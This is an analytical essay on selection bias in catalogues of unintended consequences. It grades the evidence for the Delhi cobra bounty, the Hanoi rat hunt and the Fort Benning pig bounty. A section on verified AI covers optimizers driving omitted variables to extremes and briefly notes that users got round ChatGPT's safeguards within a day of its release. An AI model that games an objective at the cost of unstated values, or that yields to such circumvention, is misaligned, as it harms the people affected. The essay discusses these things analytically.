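# Selection Bias and Doubtful Stories in Catalogues of Unintended Consequences

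## What catalogues of unintended consequences are and what they are used to prove

A catalogue of unintended consequences is a collection of cases, each chosen because a deliberate action had an effect that the people who took it did not intend. Most of the cases are public policies, such as bounties on pests, subsidies, taxes and safety rules. Opponents of reform have cited such cases in support of their position for two centuries. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used them to argue that a system which pursues a stated target will harm whatever the target leaves out.

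An online encyclopedia's list of perverse incentives is a typical catalogue. It has about two dozen entries and begins with the cobra bounty of colonial Delhi, a story that may well be false. According to a later entry, the US Congress passed strict rules in 2021 to keep sesame from getting into other foods by accident, and many companies found it cheaper to add sesame and declare it on the label. Another entry describes a United Nations carbon-credit scheme that paid so well for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a common refrigerant, that companies made more of the refrigerant. In a third, Amazon ranked its software developers in 2025 by how heavily they used AI tools, and many of them ran pointless tasks to raise their rank.

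In nearly all the entries, somebody set a rule or a reward for a purpose, other people adjusted to it, and the result went against the purpose. Otherwise the entries have less in common than the format suggests. Some describe events that researchers measured, while others are predictions. In the entry on Alberta's child-protection law, a law professor expects that enforcing the duty to report abuse would produce too many reports. The entry on fire departments explains that funding them by the number of calls may discourage fire prevention, but it names no department where this happened.

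The list of perverse incentives has no entry for a bounty that got rid of the pests, or for a labelling law that companies simply obeyed, because such cases do not qualify. Leaving them out is not a fault, but a reader would be wrong to treat the two dozen entries as a sample of what incentives do. The entries may also not have been found independently. *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, a smaller catalogue, notes that a search for the cobra effect keeps turning up the same animal stories (cobras in Delhi, rats in Hanoi, feral pigs in Georgia), so compilers are presumably drawing on the same set of examples.

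### Unintended, unforeseen, perverse, omitted

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the subject its modern form in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, in which he examined why people fail to anticipate what their actions will do. They may know too little, or reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may hold values that rule out considering consequences, and a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. They may also want the immediate result so much that they do not look past it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". This last idea is probably the closest precursor of the modern worry about stated targets.

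According to the same paper, anyone who catalogues a case as an unintended consequence has to know that the action caused the effect and what the people who acted wanted. But people revise their stated intentions afterwards, as in Merton's example of a rider who falls off a horse and explains that he was only dismounting.

An unintended consequence is an effect of a deliberate action that the people who took it did not aim at, whether harmful or beneficial, foreseen or not. Many definitions treat "unintended" and "unforeseen" as one condition; Wikipedia's *Unintended consequences* (2002), for instance, has "not intended or foreseen". Its own example shows why the two should be kept separate. Irrigation schemes bring water to farmland but can also spread waterborne diseases such as schistosomiasis, an infection with parasitic worms. The first engineer to dig a canal in a district may not know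 this. A later engineer who has read the health surveys, and digs anyway because the crops seem worth the illness, foresees the disease but does not aim at it. The disease is unintended in both cases, but only the first engineer planned the canal without knowing the risk.

A perverse effect is an unintended consequence that worsens the problem the action was supposed to solve. In a lecture on the history of the idea, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) called it "a special and extreme case" and distinguished it from the much more common case in which a side effect reduces the benefit without cancelling it. For example, compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause some accidents, but Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that they would raise the total number of deaths.

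A side effect is an effect on something other than the stated target, such as the disease when the target is crops. An omitted variable is something that an action affects but that is missing from the model or target people used to choose or approve the action. A side effect can involve an omitted variable, as when the engineer never thought about health. But if the engineer weighed health against the harvest, health was in the model, and the illness is a side effect that somebody decided to accept. An omitted variable can also lead to a perverse effect. The carbon-credit scheme, for example, counted the gas that companies destroyed but not the extra gas they would make in response.

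The famous cases do not match the conclusion people draw from them. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarises the standard objections to reform that Hirschman identified: a proposal would aggravate the problem (perversity), fail to reduce it (futility), or endanger some other goal or value (jeopardy). The argument that optimizing for a target harms what the target leaves out is a jeopardy argument, but the best-known entries in the catalogues, in which snakes, rats and pigs multiply, are perversity stories. A pest bounty that produces more pests has failed at its own target, rather than reaching it at the expense of something else.

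### Three claims a case can support

People cite a case to show that a kind of harm can happen, how it happens, or how often it happens, and they often don't say which. These three claims need very different evidence.

One true case is enough to show that unintended harm can happen. An apocryphal story, meaning one told as fact without adequate contemporary evidence, cannot show even that. But hardly anyone denies that such harm is possible, so even a true case adds little to the argument.

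To show how the harm happens, you need a case that somebody studied closely. In 2007 and 2008, for example, the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, paid hunters $40 for every feral pig's tail, and the number of pigs rose. There were reports of cheating, as in the cobra story, with hunters buying tails from meat processors. But the researchers who surveyed the pigs, whose summary *The Cobra Effect Redesigned* quotes, suspected that the hunting methods were the cause. Hunters put out bait, which fed the pigs they did not shoot, and they chose trophy animals rather than the ones whose loss would slow breeding. If that hypothesis is right, stricter checks on the tails would have changed little. A one-line catalogue entry such as "bounty on pigs, more pigs" fits both explanations.

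The claim about frequency requires a base rate, which is the share of all interventions of a given kind that had the outcome in question. All the interventions of that kind make up the reference class. If the class contains *N* interventions and *k* of them did serious harm, the base rate is *k*/*N*. A catalogue lists some of the *k* harmful interventions but gives no information about *N*, so adding more cases to it cannot establish the base rate.

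Even an accurate book about bridge collapses would not show readers how risky bridges are unless it included the total number of bridges. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to earlier writers' figures repeated in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), and better engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. If the book described twenty collapses in a decade, that is the number one would expect from 80 bridges at the older rate, or from at least 5,000 at the newer rate.

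Choosing the reference class is harder for policies than for bridges. Fort Benning's programme was a government incentive, a pest bounty and, much more narrowly, a bounty paid per tail to hunters who may use bait. Perverse effects could be rare among government incentives in general and common among bounties of that narrowest kind. The claim that "policies often backfire" is too vague to check unless the class is specified.

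Drug regulators have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and its public dashboard held more than 32 million of them in 2026. Yet the FDA warns that the data "cannot be used to calculate the incidence" of an adverse event. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the event, many events go unreported, some are reported twice, and publicity affects what people report. Even a database of that size does not correct for these flaws, and a catalogue of policies has only two dozen entries.

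Political writers have long moved from saying that reforms can backfire to saying that they often do. Hirschman quotes Herbert Spencer, writing in 1884 about legislators who "continually increased human suffering in their endeavours to mitigate it". He also criticises Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer models of society, who wrote in 1971 that programmes "at times" produce the reverse of what people want. Hirschman reports this as the doctrine that any attempt to improve society makes matters worse. That is unfair to Forrester, who claimed only that it happens, and it shows how easily even a careful reader can mistake a claim that something is possible for a claim about how often it happens.

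Hirschman thought perverse effects occur far less often than the people who invoke them claim. He argued that policy-making is mostly repetitive, so officials have the chance to notice and correct a perverse tendency, and that actions with few unintended consequences "tend to be entirely neglected". He also examined a 1936 land reform in Colombia. Local accounts held that it had turned tenants into landless labourers, because owners threw them off the land before the law could help them. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that these accounts had defamed the law, which had several useful results. His argument is plausible, but neither it nor his single example establishes how often perverse effects occur. The people he was criticising also had a plausible argument, and they had more examples.

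### Verified AI and the variable nobody wrote down

People now cite these cases against verified AI, a proposal to use an AI system's outputs only after a check shows that they meet a safety specification within a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version "guaranteed safe AI" and build it from three parts.

The world model is an explicit description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, used to predict what follows if the system takes a given action. Engineers can write one by hand, as they already do for some aircraft controllers, or have machine learning generate one for experts to audit. It needs only enough detail for the purpose at hand. The safety specification is the formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that produces a proof that an output meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it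 fails to.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. An AI system proposes a sequence, and the verifier tries to establish that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The machine may make the sequence only if the verifier succeeds. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two don't match.

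Proof is attractive because it can cover every input the model allows for, while ordinary testing can cover only some. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. But a proof holds only relative to the model, which may be wrong about the real world. If a verifier has proved that a system meets its specification over *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then according to the paper the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent if *ε* is one in ten thousand and about 37 percent if *ε* is one in a thousand.

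Variables can be omitted from either the specification or the world model. Suppose an AI system designs the irrigation canal and a verifier approves the design. If the specification mentions crops and flooding but not health, people can fall ill even if the proof is flawless and the world model is perfect. If the specification does limit illness but the model leaves out the path from standing water to parasites, the proof holds in the model but not in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model include all potential effects "relevant to the safety specification". That requirement is aimed at the missing path and doesn't help with a variable that nobody put in the specification.

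The worry grows when a strong optimizer does the designing. The usual statement of it comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, and says that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a factory might have £100 to divide between making goods and cleaning up its waste, with an objective that counts only goods. Every pound spent on cleaning lowers the score, so the highest-scoring plan is to spend nothing on cleaning.

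The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects to the word "often". It argues that the claim is not obviously true in general, since much depends on whether the objective drives its own variables to unusual values or can be met with plausible ones. If the factory's owner wants a fixed quantity of goods that £60 will pay for, nothing in the objective pushes the cleaning budget to zero. As its title indicates, the post does not regard modest-looking objectives as automatically safe. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require that a safety specification can be satisfied completely, so that the pressure to optimize can stop.

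Russell compared the problem to three fictional stories: the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Historical cases seem better because real officials had an explicit target, approved an action that met it, and then saw harm come from something they had not written down. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes an engineering case, the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the descent itself, or even a short circuit in the computer, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. The landing succeeded, and nobody had claimed that the proof covered the other risks, so the model was narrow but misled no one.

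Supporters of verified AI accept the basic point. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 paper, grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. Supporters and critics disagree about how large *ε* would be in practice and how often a specification would omit something that matters. Both are questions about frequency, so a historical case helps answer them only if we also know how many comparable plans left something out and did no serious harm.

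## The Delhi cobra bounty and what the records show

The cobra story is the best-known entry in the catalogues, and economists have named a class of perverse effects after it. In the story, British officials in Delhi thought the city had too many cobras and offered a bounty for dead ones. People began to breed cobras to collect it. When the officials found out, they stopped paying, and the breeders released their snakes, which left Delhi with more cobras than before.

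The story consists of four claims: officials paid a bounty on cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, officials cancelled the bounty because of the breeding, and the breeders released their snakes, which increased the wild population. Only the release makes this a perverse effect. If people had handed in every cobra they bred, the government would have lost money to fraud, but Delhi would have had no more cobras than before.

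Several writers have doubted the story. The economist Bibek Debroy, who then chaired the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, called it apocryphal in a 2019 column for The Week, *Cobra skin and rat tails*, and wrote that he had seen nothing to suggest it ever occurred. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) also found little evidence for it. The fullest check is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archival report by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian group that rescues snakes and campaigns for their conservation. The society searched British and Indian newspapers from 1868 to 1894, a naturalists' journal and some government proceedings.

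The documents they found about breeding come from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, three large provinces far from Delhi, and none of them concern the city. They can help settle whether something like the story happened in British India, but the claim about Delhi has to be examined separately.

### Madras pays for 1.25 million snakes

Officials had good reason to want fewer snakes. Sir Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical adviser at the India Office in London, estimated in 1878 that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India, and doctors had no treatment that worked. Bombay had offered rewards for killing snakes for more than fifteen years when Madras began its own scheme in 1872, which paid two annas (threepence) for each venomous snake.

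The Friends of Snakes Society takes its Madras figures from a London newspaper, the *Morning Advertiser*, of September 1873. It reported that people killed 74 snakes for the reward in the entire province in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Over the full year, the government paid out £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. These last two figures are at least consistent, since £15,728 pays for about 1.26 million snakes at threepence each.

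Breeders could hardly have produced the rise in the monthly count from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, although anyone who already knows the story will suspect that they did. Even with twenty young from each mother, they would have needed more than 21,000 captive females to supply that last month. More probably, the scheme had barely started at first, and a year later people in several districts had heard of it. The newspaper thought the total would have been three times as high if people in every district had been equally keen.

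Many of the dead snakes may also have been harmless. In *Wilde Hunde und anderes „Ungeziefer“* (2015), the historian Felix Eickelbeck used Indian state archives to study the colonial campaign against dangerous animals, which ran from about 1870 to 1920. He focuses on mammals but notes that telling snake species apart was one of the campaign's biggest problems.

On 28 May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward to one anna and restricted it to cobras. The *Morning Advertiser* reported this order, drawing on a medical journal, and its report contains the earliest mention of breeding that the Friends of Snakes Society quotes. The writer thought the government had "repented of its liberality" and found snake-killing too expensive. The writer added that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the money, but doubted this because the province had so much wild scrub that the supply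 of snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

The campaigners say the government's concern was "clearly" financial, and they are probably right. Madras had spent £15,728 in a single year, or about Rs 157,000 at two annas to threepence. That is nearly three-quarters of the Rs 213,689 that Eickelbeck reports for snake rewards across British India in the ten years from 1879 to 1888. The order also makes little sense as a response to cobra breeding, because it kept the reward for cobras and dropped it for every other snake.

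Still, "clearly" is too strong. The Friends of Snakes Society relies on a newspaper's account of the order and lists no proceedings of the Madras government among its sources. If the officials wrote down their reasons, the reasons would probably be in those proceedings.

### A rumour becomes an official objection

The next mention concerns Bengal. In December 1876 the *Driffield Times*, a Yorkshire newspaper, repeated an insinuation, in openly racist terms, that Indians had reared nine-tenths of the province's dead cobras in their back yards. It put the number killed in 1875 at 82,391, which would mean that about 74,000 had been reared.

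The Friends of Snakes Society finds this absurd, partly because a trial scheme in Bengal had brought in so few snakes by late 1874. One district reported 3 cobras, another 11 and another 21. An Indian newspaper called the trial an "almost complete failure". But the trial ran for six months from November, outside the snake season. In one district, people also had to catch the cobras alive and carry them for hours to a government station. The society concedes that a scheme run through the rains would have collected far more.

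Bengal could supply very large numbers of snakes. A nineteenth-century text that Victoria Institutions has put online records that Burdwan, a single Bengal district, paid out more than Rs 30,000 "in a short time" at two annas a head, or at least 240,000 snakes, apparently around 1870. The jump between 1874 and 1875 is therefore weak evidence of breeding, because people in Bengal could evidently catch 82,000 snakes when the terms were good enough.

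In Bombay the rumour affected official thinking. In April 1877 the provincial government reviewed the previous year's figures, which included 140,828 snakes destroyed in the district of Ratnagiri alone, and considered whether higher rewards would reduce deaths from snakebite. It thought they would not, and wrote in its resolution that there could be "little doubt" that raising the rewards for snakes would "put a premium on breeding them". The officials named no breeder and cited no inquiry. They were predicting what people would do if the reward went up, much like the law professor in the catalogue entry on Alberta's child-protection law.

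Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about rumours that people in Satara and Ratnagiri districts frequently bred snakes for the reward. The society's journal printed the answer as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). H. M. Phipson, the honorary secretary, considered such breeding "highly improbable", and a colleague named Vidal agreed. Phipson wrote that, of the four venomous snakes that mattered in those districts, the krait was uncommon. As far as he knew, nobody had ever got cobras to breed in confinement. The other two, Russell's viper and the saw-scaled viper, bear live young, and he doubted that anyone could breed them without a carefully built snake house.

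The Friends of Snakes Society calls this reply "unequivocal" and presents it as an expert investigation. Phipson and Vidal were experts, but they gave an opinion based on their knowledge of snakes, and nothing in the printed text suggests that anyone visited villages or questioned the people who claimed rewards. *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* ends by saying that district officers "frequently refer to rumours" of such practices and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better", which the Society leaves out. Whoever wrote this for the journal did not think Phipson's letter had settled the question.

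By 1891 snake breeding had become a standard objection to the rewards, and Fayrer rejected it in a note that the government in Calcutta circulated to the provinces. He called the objection "futile", arguing that venomous snakes take too long to reach full size for breeding ever to be profitable. The Friends of Snakes Society considers his testimony especially useful because he wanted the snakes killed and still thought breeding implausible.

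This reverses his position. Fayrer wanted an organised system of rewards throughout India and, according to Eickelbeck, also campaigned for a central government department to exterminate whole species. The fear that people would breed snakes was an argument against the rewards he was promoting, so he had a strong reason to dismiss it. He may still have been right, but his opinion deserves less weight than the campaigners give it.

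### Hatched eggs and pregnant vipers

Fayrer's reasoning also has a gap. It works if people had to hand in full-grown snakes, and Phipson's letter indicates that they did not.

Phipson thought the rumours probably came from an actual practice. Forest-dwellers often collected snakes' eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. He also thought it "quite possible" that some people briefly kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers after catching them so they could claim for the newborn snakes as well. Waiting for a female to give birth to *n* young would increase the number of rewards from one to *n* + 1. The rates in Bombay varied, but a newspaper quoted by the Friends of Snakes Society put two annas at about a day's pay in Bengal in 1874. At two annas each, ten hatchlings would have earned about ten days' wages without anyone having to raise a snake to full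 size.

This was a mild form of what the story describes, in that people adjusted their behaviour to what the government counted. The government wanted fewer dangerous snakes and paid for each dead one. People earned more from a single find by waiting for eggs to hatch. The campaigners write that the practice was not fraudulent, and that seems fair. Even so, the number of snakes killed overstated what the money had achieved, because many of the hatchlings would have died young in the wild anyway.

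Collecting eggs and pregnant females from the wild reduced the number of snakes, though, whereas the bounty in the story increased it. The young had to be dead before anyone could claim the bounty for them, so each clutch collected left fewer snakes outdoors than if people had left it alone. This is presumably why Phipson thought the government should encourage egg collecting.

A cobra farm would have further required keeping adult cobras alive and breeding them repeatedly, which Phipson had never known anyone to manage. It is also hard to see why people would breed cobras when they could collect eggs for free.

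Snake-catchers could also have farmed snakes without cages, by sparing adult females in the wild to keep up the number of snakes and collecting their eggs the next year. Neither Phipson nor the Friends of Snakes Society considers this, and there is no known evidence for it. Catchers would have had to give up a sure reward now in exchange for eggs that somebody else might find first.

### How much the missing records count

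The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary documentation of a cobra-breeding operation and no record of a prosecution. The Society is not neutral, since it wants people to stop killing snakes and economists to give up the term "cobra effect", which it calls a racist colonial fable. Its quotations from 1887 match the original text, but it reads the ambiguous evidence in its own favour, as with Fayrer. It also searched only part of the archives. It lists proceedings of the governments of Bombay and India, but none from Madras, where the reward was cut, or from Punjab, which then included Delhi.

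How much weight we should give to their finding nothing depends on how likely a breeding operation was to leave a record that they would have found. Call that probability *r*. The search was certain to find no genuine record if nobody bred cobras, and had a 1 − *r* chance of finding none if somebody did. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that breeding took place by 1 − *r*. The odds fall to a tenth of what they were if *r* is 90 percent, but hardly change if *r* is 5 percent.

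A search of official papers would almost certainly miss a family that kept a few snakes behind its hut (*r* is close to zero), so it can't rule out breeding on that scale. But in the story, people bred enough cobras to change the number in the city, and officials ended the bounty when they discovered the breeding. Those officials would have had to explain the decision in writing.

Some evidence also suggests that the colonial archives preserved records of bounty fraud. Eickelbeck found an 1874 memorandum on how to tell animal species apart, particularly their young. The government issued it because people had repeatedly passed off the cubs of other wolf-like animals as wolves to collect the reward. If this petty fraud was recorded, the discovery of cobra farms very probably would have been too. Such records might still be in the Punjab or Madras papers, and searching those would be a better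 test than anything done so far.

The case of the wolf cubs also weakens one of the campaigners' arguments. The Friends of Snakes Society points out that nobody accused Indians of breeding tigers or wolves for the reward, and infers that the rumour about snakes came from the colonial imagination. Prejudice probably helped the rumour spread, but snakes are also much easier to hide than tigers, and officials suspected reward-hunters of cheating with other animals too, correctly in the case of the cubs.

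### How the story reached Delhi

By the early twentieth century, people were repeating the allegation as fact. According to Hansard (1907), the record of the British Parliament, an MP named Rees asked in April 1907 whether the government of India still paid for dead snakes. He assumed that the rewards encouraged "professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes". John Morley, the minister responsible, answered the question about payments but did not comment on the breeding.

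In his autobiography, Mark Twain jokes about bounties that backfire. He recalls a summer when flies filled the family's house in Hartford, Connecticut, and his wife decided to pay a bounty on every fly that George, who worked for them, could kill. The children saw a chance to get rich. Twain writes that any government could have warned her that the best way to get more wolves in America, rabbits in Australia or snakes in India is to pay for their scalps: "Then every patriot goes to raising them." He evidently expected readers to know already that bounties could have this effect with several animals.

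None of these early versions mentions Delhi or describes anyone releasing snakes. In Twain's version, the snakes multiply because people raise them. As far as anyone has traced, the release appears only in modern retellings, where it turns a story about fraud into one about a perverse effect.

The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001 as the title of *Der Kobra-Effekt*, his book about mistakes in economic policy. The Friends of Snakes Society complains that he repeated the anecdote without checking the records. He was probably not the first to tell the story in its modern form, since later writers trace that version to a 1996 handbook for churches by Christian Schwarz.

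The story spread quickly after Siebert. In 2012 the radio programme Freakonomics broadcast a version told by Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor, who gave no source. The presenter remarked that the term "goes back a while", although it was eleven years old. In Mehrotra's version, people hand in cobra skins, and the release of cobras makes the problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude", which nobody could have measured. An official who supervised the snake rewards had estimated that there were about 1,000 cobras per square mile around Bangalore. A hundredfold increase, or two orders of magnitude, would mean one cobra for every 26 square metres.

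Other versions differ in the details. Lucas and Fuller (2018), in *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship*, call the story an anecdote, and in their version people bring in tails. The tails may come from the Hanoi rat bounty, which writers often describe alongside the cobra story. Consequences' *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, a newsletter from May 2026, still presents the events as fact and adds that the breeders released the snakes to save the cost of feeding and housing them. The details are becoming more precise, but none of these retellings adds new evidence.

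Nobody seems to have established how Delhi got into the story. People retelling a story about "the British government in India" may have set it in Delhi because Delhi is the capital. Mehrotra's wording fits this explanation, since he attributes the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever, the person in charge in Delhi". If so, the setting is an anachronism, because Delhi was not the capital in the 1870s. It was a district of Punjab until the announcement in December 1911 that made it the capital, as the Punjab Government's *Gazetteer of the Delhi District* (1913) records.

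Punjab did pay for snakes, however. In Eickelbeck's table for 1890, the province reported 68,501 snakes killed and Rs 8,231 paid, more than any other province spent on them. That is just under two annas a snake, the rate Fayrer had listed for Punjab in 1878. People in Delhi may well have been able to claim this bounty.

The gazetteer, an official handbook describing the district in 1912, mentions rewards only for leopards and wolves. These rewards cost an average of Rs 148 a year. The next paragraph, on snakes, lists the cobra as the most common venomous species but doesn't mention a reward for cobras or anyone breeding them. This doesn't rule out a scheme that ended decades earlier, though one might expect the handbook to mention it if released cobras had once filled the city.

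### A verdict on each claim

British officials paid for dead snakes in many provinces over several decades. They probably did so in Delhi too, under the general Punjab rate. But nobody has produced a document showing the special Delhi cobra bounty that the story describes.

Nobody has shown that people bred cobras for the bounty. Some people very probably hatched wild eggs, and a few may have kept pregnant vipers. Some may occasionally have tried to breed cobras, but this would be almost impossible to detect now. Breeding on the scale the story describes is unlikely, because cobras were hard to breed and easy to catch, and because the one group that looked for evidence of it found only rumours.

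On present evidence, the claim that officials cancelled the bounty because of breeding is false. Madras reduced its reward in 1873, and the only account we have of the decision gives cost as the reason. By 1890 the Madras scheme had shrunk to 340 snakes and Rs 49, according to Eickelbeck's table, while Bombay still reported 433,795 snakes. According to Hansard, Morley told Parliament in 1907 that provincial governments could still offer rewards as they saw fit, and that these usually cost no more than £200 a year in all. That was about Rs 3,000 at the exchange rate of the time, compared with Rs 23,556 in 1890. The rewards dwindled over decades rather than ending suddenly after a discovery of fraud. The story does have some basis, since Bombay's officials cited the fear of breeding in 1877 as an argument against paying more.

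There is no evidence that the snakes were released or that their numbers rose afterwards. The available figures also count slightly against the story. Bombay's count of snakes fell from 433,795 in 1890 to 18,022 in 1904, according to the Bombay Presidency's administration report for 1904–05. If people had been breeding snakes in large numbers and had released them as the rewards dwindled, deaths from snakebite should have risen sharply. They rose only from 1,080 to 1,129. In Delhi, the Punjab Government put the average at 15 deaths a year around 1910. Punjab as a whole had recorded 915 in 1890, or about 30 for each of its thirty or so districts, so Delhi was not unusually dangerous. These comparisons are crude. Rees complained in 1907 that village registrars blamed snakebite for almost any death they could not explain.

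Eickelbeck reports that in 1890 some of the officials who ran the campaign complained instead that ten years of rewards, for 3.7 million snakes and well over 100,000 larger animals, had hardly reduced the number of people killed. In Hirschman's terms, this is futility, not perversity. It makes a duller story than the cobra farms but is much better documented.

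## Other famous cases, sorted by the evidence for them

Other famous cases, like that of the Delhi cobras, combine facts with later additions, so it is more useful to grade the separate claims in a story than the story as a whole. Four grades are enough:

- Documented at the time: somebody in a position to know recorded the event when it happened, and the record survives.
- Documented but embellished in retelling: a contemporary record or a first-hand account supports the core of the story, but later writers added details or conclusions that it does not support.
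- Alleged without proof: people have told it as fact, perhaps from early on, but nobody has produced an account by anyone who saw it.
- Invented or a joke: the earliest known version is fiction, satire or a joke.

The breeding of cobras for the bounty is alleged without proof. Its grade would rise if somebody found a report by a Punjab official that named a village and a date. Physical evidence can also raise a grade, as can testimony from somebody who had nothing to gain by giving it. A grade should fall when people search the archive where a record ought to be and find nothing, or when a story's details become more exact as the years pass. The number of times a story has been retold should not affect its grade.

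The claim that a policy made its own problem worse needs a separate grade because it requires more evidence than the claim that people cheated. Somebody must have counted the pests before and after the policy, and there must be some reason to think there would have been fewer without it.

### Hanoi's rats, 1902

In the 1890s the French built modern sewers under their own quarter of Hanoi, and rats moved into them and came up through the toilets of French villas. Health officials knew by then that rat fleas carry bubonic plague, and in 1902 they set out to exterminate the rats. In the usual version of the story, they paid one cent for each rat's tail. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, smuggled in others from the countryside and bred more on farms outside the city, and Hanoi ended up with more rats than before.

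Most English-language accounts of the Hanoi rat hunt go back to one historian, Michael Vann. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he was reading tax and road-building documents in the French colonial archives when he came across a file on the destruction of animals in the city. It held between 100 and 120 printed sheets recording the number of rats killed each day in two districts of Hanoi, from about April to July 1902. Vann read out some of the figures on Freakonomics, including 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. According to Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, another interview with Vann, the counts later fell to a few thousand, then a few hundred, then a few dozen, and the last page reports none.

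The daily counts come from records made at the time, although officials may have counted badly. The counts are not evidence of fraud, and nothing in the file explains why they rose or fell. Vann later spent many years piecing together the rest, including the tailless rats, the farms and the smuggling, from other archives, memoirs and medical records in France and Vietnam.

It is also unclear whether the daily counts come from the tail bounty. In the version on Freakonomics, hired squads of Vietnamese rat-catchers killed those thousands of rats in the sewers, and officials offered the public a bounty only after the squads had made no visible difference. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, an article based on a conversation with Vann, gives the same order. But in Franceschini's interview, the sewer workers went on strike almost at once,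 and the hundreds of thousands of dead rats came after the offer of money for tails. If the first order is right, the daily counts, which are the best-documented figures in the story, predate the tail bounty that made it famous.

Accounts of the cheating differ too. On Freakonomics, a health official visits a village just outside the city and discovers a rat farm. Gilbert describes farms in several villages and tailless rats just outside Hanoi, while in Saigoneer's article the tailless rats are in the city itself. None of these versions names the official or the village, or gives a date. People often vary the details when they tell a story aloud, so this need not count heavily against Vann. He published the research in a journal in 2003, and the graphic history by Vann and Clarke reprints some of the primary sources. Other historians can therefore check his work, which nobody can do with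 the cobra anecdote that Mehrotra told on Freakonomics.

Another weakness is that the testimony comes mostly from one side. Saigoneer notes that French accounts are plentiful and Vietnamese ones are hard to find, and officials whose campaign was failing had a reason to blame the people they were paying. Still, the French officials reported finding farms, whereas Bombay's officials had only predicted snake breeding.

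The fraud in Hanoi therefore probably deserves the top grade, based on one historian's reading of the archives. The claim that the bounty increased the number of rats deserves a lower grade. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious because their money was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi", but neither he nor his interviewers cite a count of living rats. The new sewers gave rats a home without predators, and ships and trains kept bringing more from China, so their numbers could have risen without the bounty.

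Some kinds of cheating would not have added rats to Hanoi. Someone who caught a wild rat, cut off its tail and let it go would have collected the bounty without changing the number of rats. Smuggling would have added rats only if they arrived alive and some escaped. If people smuggled in only the tails, the bounty killed rats in the countryside, which didn't help Hanoi but didn't make its problem worse. Rat farms would have added rats if the farmers let them out, and Franceschini quotes Vann as saying that they did. Nobody knows how many rats this added. The increase is alleged without proof, and the story as a whole is documented but embellished.

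### Fort Benning's pigs, 2007–2008

Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams were already studying wild pigs at Fort Benning when the Army introduced a bounty on them. They used automatic cameras to count the pigs in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each between July 2007 and February 2008, and reported the results in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (2017). The bounty was $25 a tail at first and rose to $40 in January 2008, after hunters complained about the price of fuel.

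In the southern area, where hunters could put out bait, set traps and shoot at night, the estimated density more than doubled, from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre. In the northern area, where the Army banned all three, it rose from 1.58 to 1.95. The northern estimates are too imprecise to show a real increase, since their 95 percent confidence intervals (1.15 to 2.18 and 1.49 to 2.54) overlap widely. The increase in pigs in at least part of the post during the bounty is about as well documented as anything in the catalogues.

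The cause of the rise is much less certain. Ditchkoff and colleagues only "hypothesize" that bait and trophy hunting caused it. The Army gave hunters 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of cafeteria leftovers. Robert Holtfreter, who led the fieldwork, told Freakonomics that the post had perhaps 1,000 pigs at the start, which works out to about 140 pounds of extra food per pig. Adult males made up 45 percent of the pigs that hunters killed in the southern area, and the remaining males could mate with all the females.

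But the same paper mentions other causes. A severe drought was easing, and in autumn 2007 the oaks produced far more acorns than usual. The southern area was mostly bottomland hardwood forest, where oaks are common, and the northern area was mostly upland pine. So the pigs that had more bait probably had more acorns too, and comparing the two areas can't separate the effect of the bait from that of the acorns.

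Some of the figures count against bait as the main cause. The number of young pigs per adult female rose from 1.06 to 3.38 in the southern area, but it also rose from 1.00 to 2.91 in the northern area, where nobody was allowed to put out bait. We would expect a rise in both areas if acorns or the end of the drought mattered most. But the ratios come from only three to twelve family groups per survey, so they are weak evidence.

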